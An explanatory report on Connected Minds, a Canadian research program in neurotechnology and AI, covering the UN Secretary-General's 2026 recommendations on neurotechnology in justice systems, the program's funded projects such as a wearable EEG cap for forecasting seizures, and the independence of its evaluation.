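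Canadian courts have considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases, including end-of-life decisions, but have not treated it as decisive, according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler's research on neuroscientific evidence in law*.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres submitted the report, *Human rights in the administration of justice*, to the General Assembly in August 2026. He makes ten non-binding recommendations to governments. The broadest is to prohibit any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including brain-based lie detection, attempts to decode thoughts or memories, and technology that alters brain activity. He also recommends that governments ban the use of neurotechnology for torture or social control, and that courts reject neural data obtained through torture or in violation of freedom of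 thought.

For uses that remain legal, Guterres recommends consent that is informed, explicit and revocable, with access to an independent lawyer. Courts should examine any claim of consent very closely, because a prisoner who hopes for early release isn't entirely free to refuse a test. Independent scientists should check whether a method is valid and reliable for the kind of person the authorities used it on, because a test that works on student volunteers in a laboratory may fail on a frightened suspect.

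Beyond policing, Guterres asks governments to give neural data the highest level of legal protection, limit its sale and reuse, and urge companies to examine how their products affect human rights. These measures are needed because data collected for one purpose can be used for another. *Could your brain data be used against you?* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the Secretary-General's warning that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness devices, or that someone could introduce them in court. For example, if a driver agrees to wear a headband to stay awake, its recordings might be used in a trial about a crash.

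People who depend on a brain implant can't protect themselves by taking it off, so a privacy policy that makes them choose between sharing their data and not using the product gives them little choice. Ian Burkhart, an early recipient of an implanted brain-computer interface, which links the brain directly to a machine, spoke at the program's 2025 conference. Participants repeatedly discussed the idea that users should be partners at every stage of development, with attention to their autonomy and to how others handle their data.

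Connected Minds' main effort to influence regulation is its 16-month pilot with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI). York University says the partners will connect UN standard-setting with Canadian lawmaking and practical guidance for regulators. They promise policy documents and a framework that others can apply to different technologies. The partners announced these plans a month before the UN report was dated.

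*Advancing Neurotechnology Through Responsible, Human-Centred Innovation* (2026), Connected Minds' November statement on the UN report, differs in emphasis from the position of Secretary-General Guterres, who wants to prohibit some uses of neurotechnology outright. Connected Minds calls for "an adaptable yet structured innovation environment" and spends much of the statement describing its own work with researchers, health care providers and people with neurological conditions. It also presents its federal funding as evidence of Canada's commitment to human rights and responsible innovation.

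The difference is understandable, because Guterres was writing about courts and prisons and the program mostly works on health. But Connected Minds also pays researchers to develop neurotechnology, including a wearable brain monitor, so it has an interest in rules that allow such products. Its researchers' advice is valuable because they know what the devices can do. CIGI's independence may help balance the program's interest. If the pilot runs on schedule, it will end around November 2027. By then, the partners should be able to tell lawmakers when police may demand stored recordings from a headband's manufacturer, and whether an employer may require a driver to wear a headband.

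## What the funded projects combine and what they have produced

Connected Minds is funding a wearable brain monitor for people with epilepsy. Its developers are one of five teams that shared $7.5 million in Team Grants in July 2025. These five projects are the best guide to the program's priorities because they received much more money than the 21 Seed Grant projects, which shared at most about $1.6 million over three rounds.

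### A brain monitor for epilepsy

A single neuron's electrical signal is far too weak to reach the scalp, so an EEG records the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Even that signal is usually only tens of millionths of a volt. During a seizure, large groups of neurons fire together abnormally, which often visibly changes the recording. Many people with epilepsy also have brief abnormal spikes between seizures, which help doctors diagnose the condition.

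A recording made during an appointment captures only a short period of brain activity. In epilepsy, abnormal activity follows patterns that differ from person to person and can span hours, a day or many days, according to *Ultra-Long-Term-EEG Monitoring (ULTEEM) Systems*. Implanted electrodes can track those patterns, but they require surgery and will probably remain limited to people whose seizures don't respond to drugs.

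Hossein Kassiri, an electrical engineer at York, and Gavin Winston, from medicine at Queen's, lead the team developing an alternative. They plan a custom-fitted cap that people can wear at home, with chips that run AI software. Connected Minds says the chips will detect abnormalities and forecast seizures in real time.

Forecasting is much harder than detection. To detect a seizure, software looks for a pattern that is already in the recording, and it can then alert a relative or log the event for a doctor. To forecast one, it has to estimate the chance of a seizure that hasn't started. A good forecast would let the wearer avoid risks such as climbing a ladder, but false alarms can easily outnumber useful ones. Suppose someone has seizures on 10 days out of 300. Software that warns on 90% of those days, and wrongly warns on 10% of the others, would produce 9 useful warnings and 29 false ones.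 Connected Minds and the two universities give no accuracy figures for the cap in their announcements.

Any forecast also depends on a clean recording. Kassiri explains in York University's *York U researchers look to transform healthcare with revolutionary brain technology* (2024) that talking, blinking or frowning can drown out the brain's signal. He and Alireza Dabbaghian, a former doctoral student, put electronics inside each electrode to identify this noise and remove it immediately. They had a working prototype by December 2024, seven months before the Team Grant was announced, so the grant builds on the electrode rather than having produced it. York credited support from its research office, its free legal clinic for inventors and a $125,000 federal grant for turning research into products.

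Unstable contact between an electrode and the scalp also weakens the signal, and extra pressure improves the contact but can make the device uncomfortable, according to *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes*. *A wireless EEG system may mitigate hair texture biases* found that, in children with epilepsy, thick hair made it harder to attach the electrodes of a conventional wired system. The researchers reported no such problems with a wireless system, but had yet to fully evaluate its signal quality or how well it detects seizures.

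A bad fit can also affect the software. People who get poor recordings contribute less usable data, and an AI model trained mostly on other people's data may miss more of their seizures. A team therefore has to consider fairness while designing the cap.

People with epilepsy and their caregivers contribute through workshops, with partners including Epilepsy Toronto. A separate British project shows more clearly what such workshops can decide. In UKRI's *Individuals with epilepsy help design device to forecast seizures*, patients, carers and clinicians discuss how complex a forecast should be, how to portray risk, and whether an app should alert carers. An engineer can calculate how many false alarms a setting will produce, but the wearer is better placed to decide whether 9 useful warnings justify 29 false alarms. The wearer may also care whether colleagues can see the cap. Recording only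 at night would avoid some of the stigma but would miss what happens during the day.

The project also covers legal and ethical questions about brain data and long-term monitoring. For example, months of recordings could reveal a seizure that the wearer hasn't mentioned to an employer. If someone relies on a forecast of low seizure risk and then has a seizure on a staircase, a court may have to decide whether the manufacturer is responsible. Running the AI on a chip in the cap could reduce how much data leaves the cap, but a neurologist would probably still want to check the original recording.

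In 2024, Kassiri and the co-inventor intended to license their electrodes to existing headset makers and also build their own headset. The team's ethicists can influence how its cap handles data, but another company could put the same electrodes in a product with much weaker privacy rules.

Neuroscience and Behaviour supplies the medical knowledge of seizures, Intelligent Technologies the electrodes and chips, and Society the work on law, ethics and patients' lives. Choosing the false-alarm setting requires all three pillars, so the project is a good example, at least in theory, of what the program means by integration.

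### The other four Team Grants

The remaining teams combine the pillars less evenly. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the published descriptions. In the table, "new technology" means the program's third goal, using predictions to guide research and technology.

| Project | Neural or clinical part | Machine part | Social part | Main goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable EEG for epilepsy | Seizure patterns | Electrodes and AI chips | Brain-data law and ethics | New technology |
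| When People Talk, Listen Completely | Clinical support for speech impairments | AI communication tools | Workplace design and employer education | New technology |
| Creative Collectivities | Neuroscience of group dynamics | AI and virtual reality | Theatre companies and community groups | Understanding |
| Biskaabiiyaang | Memory, learning and connection | Multiplayer virtual world | Anishinaabe teachings and governance | New technology |
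| Healthy aging (CINTHeA) | Markers of aging and cognitive health | Robots and mobile assessments | Needs of older adults and caregivers | New technology |

"When People Talk, Listen Completely," led by Claire Davies of Queen's and Shital Desai of York, has the weakest connection to neuroscience. The universities mention clinicians but no brain research. That may suit the problem, which is that many Canadians with speech impairments can't get jobs. A faster communication device won't help an applicant if the interviewer stops listening, so the team is also preparing workplace guidelines and educational materials. York says the research teams now work from priorities identified at an early workshop: inclusive workplace design, ethical AI and community engagement.

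Creative Collectivities comes closest to addressing the program's basic question about groups of people and machines. Laura Levin of York and Michael Wheeler of Queen's are working with neuroscientists, computer scientists and five theatre companies to study how AI, virtual reality and immersive theatre affect how people behave together. Theatre suits this research because a director can change one thing, such as letting software respond to the audience, and then repeat the show for a different group.

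The universities don't say what the neuroscientists will measure. If they recorded audience members' brain activity and tracked how the whole group behaved, they could begin to test Theme II's assumption that a difference in one brain leads to a difference in a community. The team also hopes to counter loneliness and polarization, but that would be much harder to show because the researchers would have to follow people long after they left the theatre.

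Biskaabiiyaang is an online world in which players learn Anishinaabemowin, an endangered Indigenous language, and Anishinaabe teachings through story-based quests. Maya Chacaby, an Anishinaabe scholar at York, leads the project with Rebecca Caines, and its partners include the Nokiiwin Tribal Council. Queen's University's *Driving ethical innovation* (2025) reports that Gunnar Blohm, the program's vice-director, is also contributing. The project's neuroscience and psychology research includes work on how to personalize learning in the game.

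The team follows the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession) for First Nations data. A community owns its information collectively, controls how others collect and use it, and decides who has access to it. Possession means that the community holds the data itself or through someone who answers to it. Possession matters in a virtual world because a community could nominally own players' voice recordings but struggle to delete them from a company's servers.

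OCAP could also limit the neuroscience. Researchers need data about the players to learn how the game affects memory, and the community could refuse to let them collect that data or use it for another study. Because the purpose of the project is to put Indigenous people in charge of the technology, the researchers have to accept that some experiments won't happen.

In the aging project, Co-creating Intelligent Neuro-Technologies for Healthy Aging (CINTHeA), James Elder of York and Vincent DePaul of Queen's are developing social-support robots and portable tests meant to match laboratory quality. The researchers are also looking for biological signs of aging and cognitive decline that AI could monitor. Ontario's Universities' *Advancing Responsible AI Research* describes possible uses in long-term care, including assessing the risk of falls. Constant monitoring might catch problems early,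 but it could also make care home residents feel watched, so they need a say in when it stops.

### Seed Grants and prototypes

The smaller grants cover a much wider range of subjects, and some have little to do with the brain or AI. York University's *Connected Minds awards inaugural seed grants* describes the first round, in which Joseph DeSouza received funding to study whether learning or relearning the Cree language improves health. Participants attend a language program on the land, and researchers assess their brain function and emotions. Matthew Pan's project uses robotics and smart textiles to add touch to live theatre in virtual reality.

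Michael Kalu is working with Black, Indigenous and other racialized older adults to design a wearable device that tracks their mobility and health. Kalu says in the program's impact report that time off from teaching made it possible to meet repeatedly with older adults and their families. This is a modest result, but it addresses a practical obstacle to co-creation, since a professor with a full teaching schedule may not have time to build relationships with participants.

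York University's *Connected Minds awards second round of funding* lists eight more projects. Usman Khan's team is developing a machine learning tool to improve water treatment in a Ugandan refugee settlement, a project with no obvious neuroscience component. Liya Ma is comparing brain signals in humans and marmosets, which are small monkeys, to find which brain regions produce the EEG signal that follows an error. Her study has little direct connection to society, although she hopes it will support more reliable wearable EEG devices.

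Two other projects in that round test technologies that people already use. Ozzy Mermut is studying sensors that shine light into the body and can be less accurate on darker skin because melanin absorbs light. The team is making artificial tissue, which lets researchers vary the melanin while keeping everything else the same. Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari is designing fairness tests for large language models, particularly when they are used to classify text as positive or negative. A tester could, for instance, change only the religion mentioned in a sentence and see whether the classification changes. Tests like these could influence products that Connected Minds doesn't control if manufacturers or regulators adopt them.

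Connected Minds' latest seven projects, listed in *Supporting research that moves us forward*, include a second one led by Kassiri, for a brain implant that treats epilepsy with electrical stimulation. A computer model of the patient's brain, called a "digital twin", would simulate different patterns of stimulation and identify the one most likely to work at that moment. The system would then learn from the brain's response and adjust the treatment. Because a wrong choice could directly affect the brain, the team plans to build in safety limits and oversight by clinicians.

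The same round also funds research on the social effects of existing technology. Poonam Puri's team is studying how cryptocurrency fraud affects victims' mental health. Its partners include the Ontario Securities Commission, so the findings can go directly to a regulator. Vijay Mago's team is combining administrative records, surveys and personal accounts to examine how digital technology affects the mental health of people experiencing homelessness, whose internet access is often unstable.

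Connected Minds also pays for prototypes. The first award went to Alvine Belle for CiteFair, a tool that addresses gender bias in whose work computing researchers cite. A later award, worth up to $50,000, supports a knee brace with sensors that measure leg movement and machine learning software that interprets the measurements. According to YFile's *York U team creates intelligent knee brace to transform recovery, mobility care* (2026), William Gage and two engineers have built a working model.

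Gage's team has shown that it can put the sensors into a brace, but hasn't yet established how accurately the brace measures movement. The next step is to compare it with laboratory equipment. The brace has to be accurate to be useful, because a doctor couldn't reliably detect that a patient's knee bends five degrees further than it did last month using a brace that can be wrong by ten degrees. The team wants to try the brace later on people with osteoarthritis, whose movements may differ from those of healthy volunteers.

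### Predicting seizures and predicting disruption

Judging by their descriptions, most of the funded projects focus on developing new technology. Of the 21 Seed Grant projects, 13 mainly develop a device, an AI model or a treatment, two test existing technologies for bias, and six study people, brains or communities. Four of the five Team Grant projects also focus on building something. Some projects fit more than one category.

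The second long-term goal, predicting how technology will disrupt society, gets the least attention. None of the 26 teams describes a plan to make such a forecast, though several want to predict events in individuals, such as seizures or falls. Achala Rodrigo's team is exploring whether software can use behavioural and brain data to identify students at risk of mental illness or addiction. A forecast about society would cover what happens after universities adopt such software. For example, students might avoid counselling because they expect it to raise their risk score, which would leave the software with less information about the people who most need help.

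Short public descriptions may leave out some of this work, especially since Seed Grant applicants must address all three goals. The preference for technology is also understandable, because a team can finish a prototype within a two-year grant, while a forecast about society may take a decade to check.

The teams could still learn more about social effects from the technology they are already building. For example, the epilepsy researchers could track whether people go out less after a high-risk forecast, or whether relatives start checking on them constantly. They could use a small trial to predict the effects of wider use, then change how the cap gives warnings before a company sells it. This would serve all three goals, and most of the extra cost would be for interviews and follow-up.

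The Transformative Futures Grants could also change the balance. Connected Minds says in its overview of funding opportunities that these projects must have the potential to "fundamentally alter research trajectories" across the three pillars. The overview doesn't name the 2026 recipients, and a project could meet that requirement without making any predictions about society.

### Published results and outside review

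Connected Minds requires researchers to acknowledge its support in their publications and include the grant number, CFREF-2022-00010. Searches for that number have found no papers from the five Team Grant projects, though such searches can easily miss one. The July 2025 announcements describe goals such as better epilepsy care and fairer workplaces but include no sample sizes or measured outcomes, which is normal at the start of a grant.

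In the program's 2025 impact report, Christopher Barrett, a McGill University professor who works with Mermut on brain-machine interfaces, says the program's support was "instrumental" in three research papers. Farhana Zulkernine of Queen's produced two peer-reviewed papers through a collaboration in the United Arab Emirates supported by a travel award. These papers show that the money helped people work together, but the report doesn't give their titles or findings.

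If Biskaabiiyaang helps people learn Anishinaabemowin, Connected Minds will deserve only part of the credit, because the game also has outside funding. Connected Minds reports that Chacaby secured almost $1 million in federal money for it. The lieutenant governor of Ontario visited the program to learn about the project in January 2025, six months before the Team Grant announcement.

Much of the impact report counts activities and spending. It lists $155,573 in travel awards for 27 scholars and trainees, and $81,577 for 15 activities that share research with the public and other groups. These figures don't measure whether the trips and activities changed anyone's research.

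The report also includes praise from Judy Illes, director of Neuroethics Canada and chair of the program's External Advisory Board. The board brings in experienced people from outside the two universities, but it isn't fully independent of the funded work. Its members include senior figures from Baycrest, which is a partner in the healthy aging project, and from the Vector Institute, which collaborates on two Seed Grant projects.

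Several Team Grant researchers also help run the program. Besides Blohm, they include Levin, Elder and DePaul, whom the impact report lists as committee leads. Such overlaps are common when a program recruits leaders from among its strongest researchers, and Connected Minds has a conflict-of-interest policy for its competitions. But the overlaps make independent evaluation of the projects more important. An independent evaluator of the epilepsy cap could ask how many people wore it at home and for how long, how many seizures it missed in people with different types of hair, and what the engineers changed in response to patients' objections.
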